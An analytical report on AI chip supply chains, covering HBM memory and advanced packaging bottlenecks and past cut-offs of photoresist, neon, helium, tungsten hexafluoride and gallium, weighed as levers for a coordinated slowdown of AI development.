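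To make the stack, a memory maker etches deep, narrow holes into a wafer of DRAM dies and fills them with metal. These *through-silicon vias* will carry power and data between dies. The maker attaches the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds down the back of the wafer until the vias show, and puts tiny solder bumps on both faces. It then cuts out the dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which handles traffic between the stack and the processor. The industry standard long limited the stack's height to 720 micrometres. With twelve DRAM dies and a base die, that leaves an average of 55 micrometres for each die and the gap above it, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper.

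Samsung and Micron put a film between the layers and heat and press each die as they add it. SK Hynix melts the solder for the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Its method is quicker, and the stack carries heat away better. With either method, one bad bond can ruin a stack. If 99 percent of bonds succeed, 92 percent of stacks with eight memory dies survive ($0.99^8$), and 89 percent of those with twelve. If 95 percent succeed, only 66 and 54 percent survive, so a newcomer that is slightly less precise throws away far more memory.

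HBM also uses more silicon than ordinary DRAM, because the vias take up room and more of the dies fail. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) puts HBM at about three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, and nearly four times for the newest generation, HBM4.

Until recently, the bonding machines were also close to a monopoly. Hanmi, a South Korean firm, supplied all of SK Hynix's until SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor. In April 2025 Hanmi retaliated by pulling its service engineers out of SK Hynix's fabs. Patel and colleagues judged that without them SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products within months, possibly weeks. That estimate was never tested, because the engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, but SK Hynix evidently took the threat seriously. The episode gives some support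 to the idea that withdrawing service works faster than withholding new machines. Hanmi may not be able to do this again, since Hanwha, ASMPT and Besi are all working on rival bonders.

### Joining memory to logic

An ordinary circuit board has no room for the thousand fine wires that each HBM stack needs. CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", instead uses an *interposer*, typically a thin slice of silicon that carries wiring. TSMC bonds the logic dies and HBM stacks to it side by side, close together to keep the wires short. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board with many layers of wiring, which connects the chip to the rest of the server. A failure at this stage can waste good memory and good logic. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS yield above 98 percent. Interposer wiring is coarser than the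 wiring on a logic die, so older lithography machines can print it.

Two Japanese firms dominate the materials for the substrate. Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the build-up film that insulates the layers of copper wiring from each other. Nittobo makes most of the low-expansion glass cloth that stiffens the core and keeps large packages flat in the heat of soldering. Either firm could delay AI chips, but processors for personal computers and ordinary servers also need the film, and some phone chips sit on substrates with the same cloth. A cut-off would disrupt these products too, so the materials are worse levers than the packaging they go into. Other Asian suppliers are trying to sell alternatives, though chipmakers would have to qualify them first.

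### How slowly memory supply responds

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still sell nearly all HBM, though Samsung has gained ground. The second-quarter 2026 revenue shares below come from Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). With these shares, the market's concentration index is about 3,900, only slightly lower than before. The capacity estimates cover all DRAM and come from Wang, Xie and Patel's *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026).

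| Maker | Share of HBM revenue | DRAM wafers a month, end of 2026 | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 720,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 |
| SK Hynix | 50% | 595,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Micron | 18% | 385,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 115,000 |
| CXMT (China) | Negligible | 350,000 | 85,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |

Together the four add 190,000 wafers a month in 2026, an increase of about 10 percent, during the worst memory shortage in decades. AI caused the shortage. Fortune (2026) estimates that an AI server needs eight to ten times as much DRAM as an ordinary one. It also needs far more HBM than any consumer device. AIChE's *RAMageddon* (2026) reports that by May, DRAM prices were three to five times their earlier level.

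DRAM supply grew very little in response to a large price rise. In the third quarter, DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year before, while shipments were up only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year before.

Memory makers had plenty of money. In the first quarter of 2026, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had operating margins of 73 to 84 percent. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter from the industry's trade association to four US cabinet members, forecasts that spending on memory equipment will rise 29 percent to $52 billion in 2026 and reach $57 billion in 2027. The letter also forecasts that memory output will grow by 19 percent a year, and says that demand is straining supplies of chemicals, gases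 and other materials too.

Memory makers have run out of cleanroom space for new equipment. A new memory fab takes years to build, then more time to reach good yields (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026, *Memory Mania*). Past experience has also made the makers cautious. During a shortage in the 1990s, firms announced about 50 new fabs in two years. Prices then fell by more than 60 percent, and most of the industry's 20 or so suppliers eventually disappeared. Wang and colleagues expect the present shortage to widen in 2027 and perhaps last through 2028.

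TrendForce's November forecast has DRAM prices rising more slowly through 2027 but not falling, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) cites more pessimistic industry sources, who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. Production can hardly fall that far while fabs are running at full capacity, so the sources are probably describing what is left for ordinary buyers after the makers have served their AI customers.

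All this is good evidence that nobody can build new memory fabs quickly, but weaker evidence about how soon a state could replace lost HBM, because a firm that already makes DRAM can convert existing lines. Conversion requires tools for the vias, bumps and stacking, but no new fab. A state willing to take memory from phones could therefore move faster than the market did in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. HBM needs three times the silicon for the same capacity, so the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand.

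The shortage also tests whether a high price for HBM alone would slow AI. So far it has not, but that may be changing. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the big cloud companies will nearly double their capital spending in 2026 and raise it by another 50 percent in 2027. It expects memory's share of that spending to rise from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by nearly a tenth in 2027. A heavy tax on memory might have a similar effect, at least while supply stays this tight.

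### Other kinds of memory

The example model allows a rough comparison of the alternatives. The speeds are upper limits for a single user. The comparison uses three gaming cards because the model doesn't fit in one card's 32 gigabytes.

| Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, with HBM3E | 8 | 114 |
| H100, with HBM3 | 3 | 43 |
| A100, with HBM2E | 2 | 29 |
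| Three Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards, with graphics memory | 5.4 | 77 |
| Twelve DDR5 modules in an ordinary server | 0.6–1.2 | 9–17 |

An agreement that restricted only the latest generation of HBM would leave a large gap. Using older HBM reduces performance by a factor of two to four, a tolerable loss that developers could offset by buying more chips with the previous generation. The gap is easy to close because the same few suppliers make the older generations. A treaty could define HBM by its construction, as memory dies joined by through-silicon vias, rather than by its speed.

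Ordinary DRAM is too slow for most AI work. A server could still use it to run a trained model slowly, but training a leading model with it would be impractical.

Graphics memory is a more plausible substitute for HBM. It sits on a normal circuit board around the processor, so it needs neither stacking nor an interposer. The 77 tokens in the table would require three cards to divide the work perfectly. Real speeds would be lower because the links between gaming cards are slow, and a training run on tens of thousands of cards would lose much more. Still, a developer cut off from HBM would probably turn to graphics memory first, and some already have. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports, citing TrendForce research, that AI chips are now the main source of demand for GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, and that GDDR7 is also scarce because its makers favour server DRAM. If governments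 halted HBM production, makers could use the freed wafers to produce more graphics memory. A limit on HBM would therefore also require a limit on large clusters of chips with graphics memory, which would affect a product that gamers buy.

A few designers avoid external memory. Groq and Cerebras keep the weights in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the logic die. Their chips generate text faster than any HBM chip, but one of Groq's original chips holds only about 0.23 gigabytes, so the example model would need some 300 of them. Wing's *The Memory Triopoly*, an investor's analysis, estimates that SRAM costs a hundred to a thousand times as much per gigabyte as HBM. SRAM has also almost stopped shrinking, and two successive generations of TSMC's process each fit only about 5 percent more of it into the same area. Designers could use SRAM to escape a limit on HBM, but they would need far more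 logic wafers.

### HBM from China

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the most likely source of HBM outside the control of South Korea and the United States. Its technology has advanced further than expected, but its production volume has fallen short of expectations. In October 2025 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported that CXMT would start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. Reuters reported in *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* that by the end of August 2026 the company was already making HBM3E in small quantities and two Chinese chip designers, T-Head and Cambricon, were testing it.

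Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. A stack of HBM3 delivers roughly 0.8 terabytes a second, so a chip with CXMT's memory might produce text about a third more slowly than one with true HBM3E. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory.

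The yield is consistent with an outside estimate by Wang and colleagues, who assume that 35 percent of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 are usable and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. A 70 percent survival rate over eight bonds means each bond succeeds 95.6 percent of the time. At the same success rate per bond, 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent.

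*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume as of late November. CXMT has had little reason to hurry, since ordinary DRAM earns it more and gives over three times as much memory per wafer. Wang and colleagues expect pressure from Beijing to change CXMT's priorities. They estimate that the company devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

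At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a wafer holds about 1,400 gigabytes, of which 350 would be usable at a 25 percent yield. At 55,000 wafers a month, a year's output would be some 230 million gigabytes, enough for 1.2 million chips with the GB200's 192 gigabytes each. That is about 5 percent of world HBM demand in 2026, based on figures from Chiam and colleagues. The estimate probably overstates the capacity of CXMT's dies. A 5 percent share matters little in the present market, but it would be nearly all the world's new HBM if every other supplier had stopped. A slowdown based on HBM would therefore need China's consent by about 2027.

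CXMT's history also gives a rough idea of how long replacement takes. The company began in 2016 with patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German firm, and needed most of a decade to become a serious DRAM maker. It then took about two years from starting work on HBM3E to sending out samples. It did this without EUV machines, and Micron has shown that the next generation of DRAM is possible without them too, so restricting EUV would do little to stop Chinese HBM. Assembly may not hold China back for long either. Tom's Hardware reported in January that Chinese toolmakers were developing or already shipping their own stacking equipment.

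### Other firms that can package AI chips

Recent growth suggests that TSMC would be easier to replace in packaging than any memory maker would be in memory, despite its 90 percent share of CoWoS-type packaging. TSMC's monthly capacity grew from at most 75,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to an expected 130,000 at the end of 2026, and the company plans 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). That is an increase of more than 70 percent in a year when DRAM capacity grew by about 10 percent. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports that the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to deliver. A firm with the necessary skills could probably add a large line in one to two years.

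Demand has grown just as fast. In March Chiam and colleagues described the supply of CoWoS as tight but easing. In July TSMC's chief executive called it "extremely tight" when asked about competition from Intel (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By October the company was reportedly considering a 20 percent price increase (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

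Customers have started to look beyond TSMC for advanced packaging, and they lose little by doing so. Intel's method, EMIB, replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate where dies meet. Amazon and Google are adopting it to varying degrees for their own AI chips. ASE of Taiwan, with its subsidiary SPIL, and the American firm Amkor have already taken on CoWoS work, and Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 chips meant for China. Samsung has its own interposer method and could in principle supply a chip's logic, HBM and packaging without other suppliers.

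China is better placed in packaging than in memory, because its packaging firms face fewer export controls. SJSemi, for instance, assembles the HBM in Huawei's own supply chain. So an order from Taipei to TSMC would cause a severe shock for a year or two, after which its effect would steadily shrink.

### Who else would feel a restriction

The big AI chip designers use most HBM and CoWoS output, and the small remainder goes mostly to products such as scientific supercomputers and network equipment. The two inputs are about equally separable today, but the prospects for separating HBM are better.

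A halt in HBM production would help the makers of phones and personal computers. HBM accounts for about 9 percent of all DRAM by Chiam and colleagues' figures, but it uses more than a fifth of the wafers because it needs three times as much silicon for the same capacity. If memory makers used those wafers for ordinary DRAM, its supply would grow by more than a quarter. Memory makers would also lose less than one might expect from giving up HBM, because ordinary DRAM has been at least as profitable in 2026. Their losses would grow once the shortage ended and prices fell, and would be noticeable in South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are among the largest companies.

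Packaging is slowly becoming less specific to AI chips. Morgan Stanley forecasts that AMD will use more of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for general-purpose processors in 2027 (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Much of the demand for those processors comes from AI agents, so the shift away from AI is smaller than the forecast suggests. Apple and Nvidia are the dominant customers for TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

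Advanced logic is moving the other way. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, as phone makers move to the next generation. By then, a limit on 3-nanometre wafers might fall almost as narrowly on AI as a limit on HBM would. Designers could get round the wafer limit by returning to the 5-nanometre class, which Blackwell uses, but every leading AI training chip needs HBM, whatever the generation of its logic.

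| Question | HBM | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | South Korea (83% of revenue) and the United States; China for CXMT | Taiwan, with alternatives under the United States, South Korea and China |
| Replacement time | About 2 to 4 years for an existing DRAM maker, at low yields; a decade from nothing | About 1 to 2 years |
| Buffer time | A few months, mainly from buyers' stocks | About two months, plus stocks of finished chips |
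| Separability | Very good, apart from the graphics-memory loophole | Good, but slowly declining |
| Can the parties check? | Few sites, but inspectors would need to go inside | Harder, with more firms and plants |

The buffer for HBM is short partly because the shortage has left little unsold memory. It would be longer if makers started no new wafers but finished those in progress, since a wafer spends three to four months in the fab. The parties to an agreement would also have to account for a quick restart, because a maker that had switched its lines to ordinary DRAM but kept its stacking tools could ship HBM again within about half a year.

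The main weakness of a limit on HBM is that it is hard to verify. HBM and ordinary DRAM are made in the same fabs, and outsiders have badly misjudged how much of each a fab makes. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's capacity for drilling vias to match Micron's by the end of the year. Ten months later, using CXMT's stock-market filings, Wang and colleagues estimated that HBM had accounted for only 2 percent of its wafers at the end of 2025. Some of the tools may have been idle, and idle tools could be restarted suddenly. Huawei is also selling AI chips with its own brand of HBM, and Downing could find no named source for that memory.

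## What happened when photoresists, gases and minerals were cut off

Since 2019, wars and export controls have interrupted supplies of several chipmaking materials, and in two cases removed roughly a third or more of world supply within days. Prices doubled or tripled, and some rose further, but there is no record of a chipmaker cutting output by much as a result. But each loss was partial, and other sellers rushed to fill the gap, which they would have agreed not to do in a coordinated slowdown.

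### How photoresist works

Photoresist is the most promising lever among these materials because Japanese firms make nearly all of the kind that EUV machines need, and it spoils within about a year.

Advanced fabs use *chemically amplified* resists, which researchers at IBM developed in the early 1980s. The liquid contains a compound called a photoacid generator and a polymer, which is a long-chain molecule. Protective groups of atoms attached to the polymer stop it from dissolving in the developer. The resist works in three steps.

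1. Where light lands, the photoacid generator releases acid.
2. The fab bakes the wafer, and the acid strips the protective groups off the polymer. The acid is a catalyst, so it survives each reaction and moves on to the next. One acid molecule can strip a hundred groups or more. Another additive, the quencher, neutralises acid that strays into the dark areas.
3. An alkaline developer washes away the polymer that has lost its protection and leaves the rest.

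EUV depends heavily on this amplification because it supplies so few photons. The energy of a photon is $E = hc/\lambda$, which gives about 92 electronvolts at 13.5 nanometres and 6.4 at 193, so for the same total energy an EUV machine delivers about one-fourteenth as many photons as a 193-nanometre machine. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons reach each square nanometre, and the film absorbs only some of them.

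A few parts per billion of ammonia in the air can neutralise enough acid in the resist to spoil a pattern. Resist also changes slowly in the bottle, even under refrigeration. Makers usually guarantee it for six months to a year, so a fab can't stockpile several years' supply.

Small differences between batches of resist can also ruin wafers. In January 2019 TSMC found that one supplier's resist contained a stray polymer. It scrapped so many wafers that it expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter. Fabs are slow to qualify a new resist because they risk such losses.

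Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that the United States and its partners control many lesser-known inputs to advanced chips. Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, make about nine-tenths of the world's advanced photoresist and nearly all EUV photoresist. A fund backed by the Japanese government bought JSR in 2024, which gives the government some influence over the company beyond export laws.

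### Japan's curbs on South Korea

On 4 July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences, which could take up to 90 days, for exports to South Korea of EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in foldable phone screens. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korean export controls, but most observers saw the move as retaliation for a court ruling that ordered Japanese firms to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

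South Korea was then buying about 92 percent of its photoresist, 94 percent of its fluorinated polyimide and 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan. The resist rule mainly threatened Samsung's new EUV lines, since existing memory production used older resists. Hydrogen fluoride was more urgent, because every fab uses it to clean wafers and etch away silicon oxide.

The hard part of making hydrogen fluoride for chips is purifying it. Carl Jackson, who has worked in specialty gases for more than 25 years, describes the process in the ChinaTalk interview *The Chemistry of Chips*. Chemical plants turn a mined rock called fluorspar into industrial acid that is 99.9 percent pure. A few specialised firms then distil a small part of that acid to between 99.9999 and 99.999999 percent purity. The acid corrodes its containers, and fabs have permits to store only about a month's supply.

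Japanese customs recorded no exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in August 2019. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist early that month, hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of the month, and liquid hydrogen fluoride in November. Samsung and SK Hynix ran down their stocks and tested other suppliers, and neither reported a halt in production. Japan dropped the export curbs in March 2023.

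By then South Korea had largely replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Soulbrain, a Korean firm that already purified the acid, expanded its plant within months, and SK Materials began producing the gas in mid-2020. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to about 8 percent in 2022. The new plants still depended on China for industrial acid, their raw material.

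Resist was much harder to replace. Samsung turned first to a plant in Belgium that was part-owned by JSR but did not need Japanese export licences. An EUV resist from Dongjin Semichem, a Korean firm, passed Samsung's tests in December 2021, two and a half years after the curbs began. In 2022 Japan still supplied more than three-quarters of South Korea's imported photoresist.

Japan kept issuing licences, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of a long stoppage. It is better evidence about how long it takes to replace a supplier, since South Korea had money, skilled firms and a strong motive. The episode also hurt Japanese suppliers. Stella Chemifa, a leading maker of hydrogen fluoride, reported a steep fall in profit within months, and much of the Korean business never came back. Japanese firms would remember this if their government asked them to stop selling photoresist.

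### Neon from Ukraine

Neon makes up more than 95 percent of the gas in the lasers of DUV machines, where it carries energy to the small amounts of fluorine and either argon or krypton that produce the light. EUV sources don't need it. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon before Russia invaded in February 2022, and both stopped within weeks of the invasion.

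Spot prices for neon rose several-fold, and in some markets more than tenfold. But the loss hardly affected chip production, as Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry, says in the same interview with Jackson. Fabs had learned from the price spike that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Many held months of stock, and laser makers had reduced the amount of neon each machine used.

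New supply also came quickly. Air contains neon, and any large plant that separates air into oxygen and nitrogen can collect it with extra equipment. Chinese producers expanded, and the Korean steelmaker POSCO began to collect neon at its works. By 2023 prices had fallen most of the way back. This was the largest loss of all the episodes as a share of world supply, and it suggests that cutting off a gas is a poor lever when many existing plants could collect it.

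### Helium from Qatar

Helium is harder to replace because no other gas works as well for all its uses in a fab. It conducts heat well and reacts with nothing, so fabs blow it across the back of a wafer to keep the temperature even during etching. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* lists other uses, including finding leaks in vacuum chambers and carrying reactive chemicals into them.

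On 2 March 2026, after Iranian drone attacks, Qatar halted production at Ras Laffan, the gas complex where it extracts all its helium. In 2025, Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium, or a third. Jackson puts the share at 15 percent, which is hard to reconcile with those production figures. Qatar's gas company expected the damage from later strikes to take years to repair and to reduce its annual helium exports by 14 percent. According to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026), Ras Laffan was still largely offline in early April, despite a ceasefire, and 27 to 30 percent of world supply was missing.

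Transport problems made the helium shortage worse. Helium travels as a liquid in insulated containers that cost about $1 million each, and after 35 to 48 days the helium warms and begins to escape. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reports that about 200 of these containers were stuck in the Middle East. South Korea was the most exposed chipmaking country because it bought about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar.

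Helium spot prices rose 40 to 100 percent. Only about 2 percent of helium normally trades at spot prices, so most buyers felt the increase later and less sharply, through their contracts. Samsung and SK Hynix accepted higher prices in new long-term deals with Linde and Air Products, which get most of their helium from the United States. The South Korean government said it had secured about four months' supply for chipmaking. TSMC held more than two months' supply and was recycling 80 to 90 percent of the helium it used at its leading fabs.

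In mid-May, ten weeks after the halt, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin in each remaining quarter of the year. None of the other chipmakers that Hutcheson reviewed had reported cutting output. Shipments of DRAM, a type of memory chip, were still growing slightly in the third quarter. The halt may have slowed that growth a little, but the shortage of cleanrooms would have hidden a small effect.

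Helium suppliers also serve chipmakers and hospitals before less urgent users such as balloon makers. By common industry estimates, chipmaking uses about a quarter of the world's helium, so the 70 percent that remained was more than enough for every fab, provided that other users went without.

### Tungsten hexafluoride and the shutdown that did not happen

Tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) is the gas fabs use to fill the tiny vertical holes that connect one layer of a chip to the next. On a hot wafer it reacts with hydrogen and leaves metal behind:

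$$\text{WF}_6 + 3\,\text{H}_2 \rightarrow \text{W} + 6\,\text{HF}.$$

Logic chips, DRAM and HBM all need tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆). Flash memory with 200 layers needs about 200 rounds of deposition, according to TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026).

The world makes 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) a year. China has about half the capacity, while two Japanese firms, Kanto Denka Kogyo and Central Glass, make 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes, or about a quarter. The Japanese firms buy nearly all their tungsten powder from China, and the powder accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the cost of making the gas.

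China began requiring export licences for several tungsten products in February 2025. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japanese military users, and to anyone else who might strengthen Japan's forces. The ban followed remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister. Ko (2026), in *Sangdong mine eyes role in securing tungsten for chip industry*, cites Chinese customs data showing that exports of high-purity tungsten powder to Japan fell to zero from February to April. Supplies to South Korea continued, according to Sinolytics' *Targeted cut*.

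In April the Korean trade paper The Elec reported that the two Japanese firms had warned customers of possible disruption later in the year. According to Huxiu's *中国钨粉出口管制引发日本六氟化钨产业震荡* (2026), a Chinese commentary, English-language trade sites then reported the warning as a permanent shutdown from July, and Chinese social media added that the last shipment would leave on 30 June. TrendForce and Sinolytics repeated versions of the story.

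Both firms contradicted it. Kanto Denka told investors in June that it could still buy tungsten, was also using recycled material and supplies from other countries, and did not expect to stop production. Central Glass announced the same month that it had secured enough raw material to meet its orders.

The forecast in Kanto Denka Kogyo's *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026), its presentation to investors in May, fits these statements. The company expected sales of specialty gases to grow from ¥42.9 billion to ¥65.5 billion in the year to March 2027, with more in the second half than the first. It also expected tungsten costs to reduce its profits in the second half, so it evidently planned to keep buying the metal. Its Chinese plant, which makes WF6 among other gases, had started selling to Japan. Moving production into the country that controls a raw material is one way to get around a ban on exporting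 it.

Although the shutdown did not happen, chip-grade WF6 was in short supply, and by early June its price had roughly tripled in two months, to between 2.2 and 3 million yuan a tonne. In July, Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026) found in *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* that the gas was still available, but they saw a deeper bottleneck in the supply of tungsten and the time needed to qualify new sources. TSMC said the same month that it expected no effect on its operations, according to ifeng's *日本半导体大厂受中国制裁停产重要材料* (2026). In September demand was still surging as memory makers expanded, and Peric, China's largest producer, was adding capacity, according to Liu (2026) in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*. No fab is reported to have cut output for lack of the gas.

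Chipmakers can easily afford such prices because these inputs are a tiny share of their costs. At 2.5 million yuan a tonne, the price at the end of June, a year's world output would cost a little over $3 billion, or about 0.3 percent of the chip industry's $1 trillion in sales.

If the two Japanese firms had stopped, about 6,400 tonnes of the gas a year would have remained. Huxiu puts the combined needs of Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and TSMC at about 3,100 tonnes, so there would have been enough for all four, though other fabs might have gone short. The quality of the remaining gas is less certain. TrendForce reported in April that Chinese gas for the most advanced chips was still being tested, while Huxiu lists TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix as long-standing customers of Peric. Both reports may be right, because a fab can approve a gas for one process and not yet for another.

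Peric plans to add 1,000 tonnes of capacity by 2027, nearly half of what the Japanese firms make, so China's supply cut has created more business for a Chinese company. The alternatives are slower. Almonty, which owns the Sangdong mine in South Korea, plans to finish a tungsten oxide plant in 2028. Some makers of flash memory are replacing tungsten with molybdenum, but Huxiu estimates that they will use only about 30 tonnes of molybdenum for this in 2027, and the switch does not help with HBM or advanced logic.

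### Gallium and germanium from China

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. Germanium is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses, and the transistors of advanced logic chips contain a little of it. Chinese customs recorded almost no exports of either metal in the first two months, while companies waited for licences, and exports then resumed at a lower level. In December 2024 China banned sales of both metals to the United States, and in November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year as part of a trade truce.

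The price of gallium in Europe roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, and it kept rising. Germanium rose from about $1,500 a kilogram to around $5,000 by the autumn of 2025. By then, European buyers were paying more than twice as much as buyers in China for either metal. The size of this gap shows that the controls restricted supply, and it means that anyone who can get metal out of China can sell it at a profit.

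Some Chinese metal probably reached American buyers indirectly. American imports of germanium from Belgium rose in 2024 as imports from China fell, though part of the increase may have been recycled or African metal that Belgian refiners would have sold anyway. No large chipmaker reported a stoppage, but chip fabs were never the main users of these metals, so the episode is better evidence about prices and evasion than about how long a fab can run without them.

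### Why chip output held up

Stocks last longer when a loss is partial. If a fab holds stocks worth $S$ months of normal purchases and loses a fraction $L$ of its supply, the stocks last

$$T = \frac{S}{L}.$$

South Korea's four-month stock of helium would have lasted just over six months after a 65 percent loss of supply. A fab with a two-month stock that lost 30 percent of its supply could have kept running for almost seven months. Each therefore had at least half a year to find new suppliers. If all supply had stopped, South Korea would have had four months and the fab two.

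The stock figures are uncertain. Jackson says most gases arrive with barely any safety stock, and a consultant quoted by Tom's Hardware thinks chipmakers can store only about six weeks of helium. South Korea's four-month figure may include deliveries that suppliers had promised but not yet made.

Recycling reduces the amount a fab has to buy every month. A fab that recovers 80 percent of its helium needs only a fifth as much fresh gas as one that recovers none. South Korea still had about 35 percent of its normal imports after losing Qatar, so if its fabs could have gone from no recycling to 80 percent, they could have managed without Qatar indefinitely. Even after a total stop, the same change would stretch four months of stock to twenty, if the fabs could keep the helium from escaping. Recycling doesn't help with resist, which a fab can't reuse, and it does little for WF6, whose tungsten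 ends up in the chip.

A second source helps at once only if the fab has already qualified it. Building a new tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) plant and completing the tests that follow takes 18 to 24 months, but a supplier that has already passed the tests can just send more. In August 2025, for example, a fire damaged a Kanto Denka plant that makes nitrogen trifluoride, a gas used to clean the inside of chipmaking machines. The company made 90 percent of Japan's supply, according to TrendForce, and repairs were likely to take months. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, expected no immediate effect because it had stocks and other suppliers.

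Jackson credits the world's large surplus of nitrogen trifluoride. One Chinese producer makes 55,000 tonnes a year, while all of China uses about 8,000. But he also worries about the surplus, saying in the same interview that Taiwan relies entirely on Chinese supply chains and that its fabs would shut down if Beijing restricted exports of the gas. His claim about Taiwan is hard to take literally, because he also says that a typical fab buys from almost everywhere except China. The danger is real, though, because a cheap surplus in one country can drive producers elsewhere out of business. Mitsui Chemicals planned to leave the market by March 2026 because of price competition.

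A specialty gas and chemical industry with sales of about $5 billion a year supports the whole chip industry, Miller and Jackson write in *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They say it has received less attention than any other part of the supply chain. They consider American self-sufficiency unrealistic and instead recommend second sources that fabs have qualified in advance, mineral reserves, and some investment in new plants. Following this advice would make governments less exposed to China, but it would also make these materials harder to use as levers in a coordinated slowdown.

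The broadest evidence comes from older disasters. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research firm TechInsights, compares chip sales in the twelve months after nine major disasters with their five-year average. One disaster destroyed half of the world's capacity to produce a packaging material. On average, prices were 1 percent above the five-year level and unit sales were 0.5 percent above it. Hutcheson concludes that the people who manage chip supply chains are the best in the world at finding replacements.

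The comparison could understate the harm for three reasons. The five-year average is centred on each month, so it includes sales from the following two and a half years, and a long slump would lower the average as well as the sales. Sales can hold up for a while after production falls, because companies sell from stock. An average over nine disasters can also hide one that did serious harm. Still, a sudden collapse in output would probably show up in these figures, and none did.

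### What a total stop would change

None of the cut-offs removed all supply. Qatar's customers turned to the United States, Ukraine's turned to China and South Korea, and Japan's turned to Belgium. High prices gave every remaining supplier a reason to produce more. If all the suppliers of a material had agreed to stop, buyers could have turned only to smugglers or to anyone willing to build a new plant.

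These episodes are also weak evidence about AI chips in particular, because fabs choose which products to cut. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics expected a helium shortage to push chipmakers towards AI chips, which earn them more than consumer products. At AI's 2025 share of advanced logic wafers, fabs that gave AI complete priority would not have to cut any AI wafers until total advanced logic output had fallen by 88 percent.

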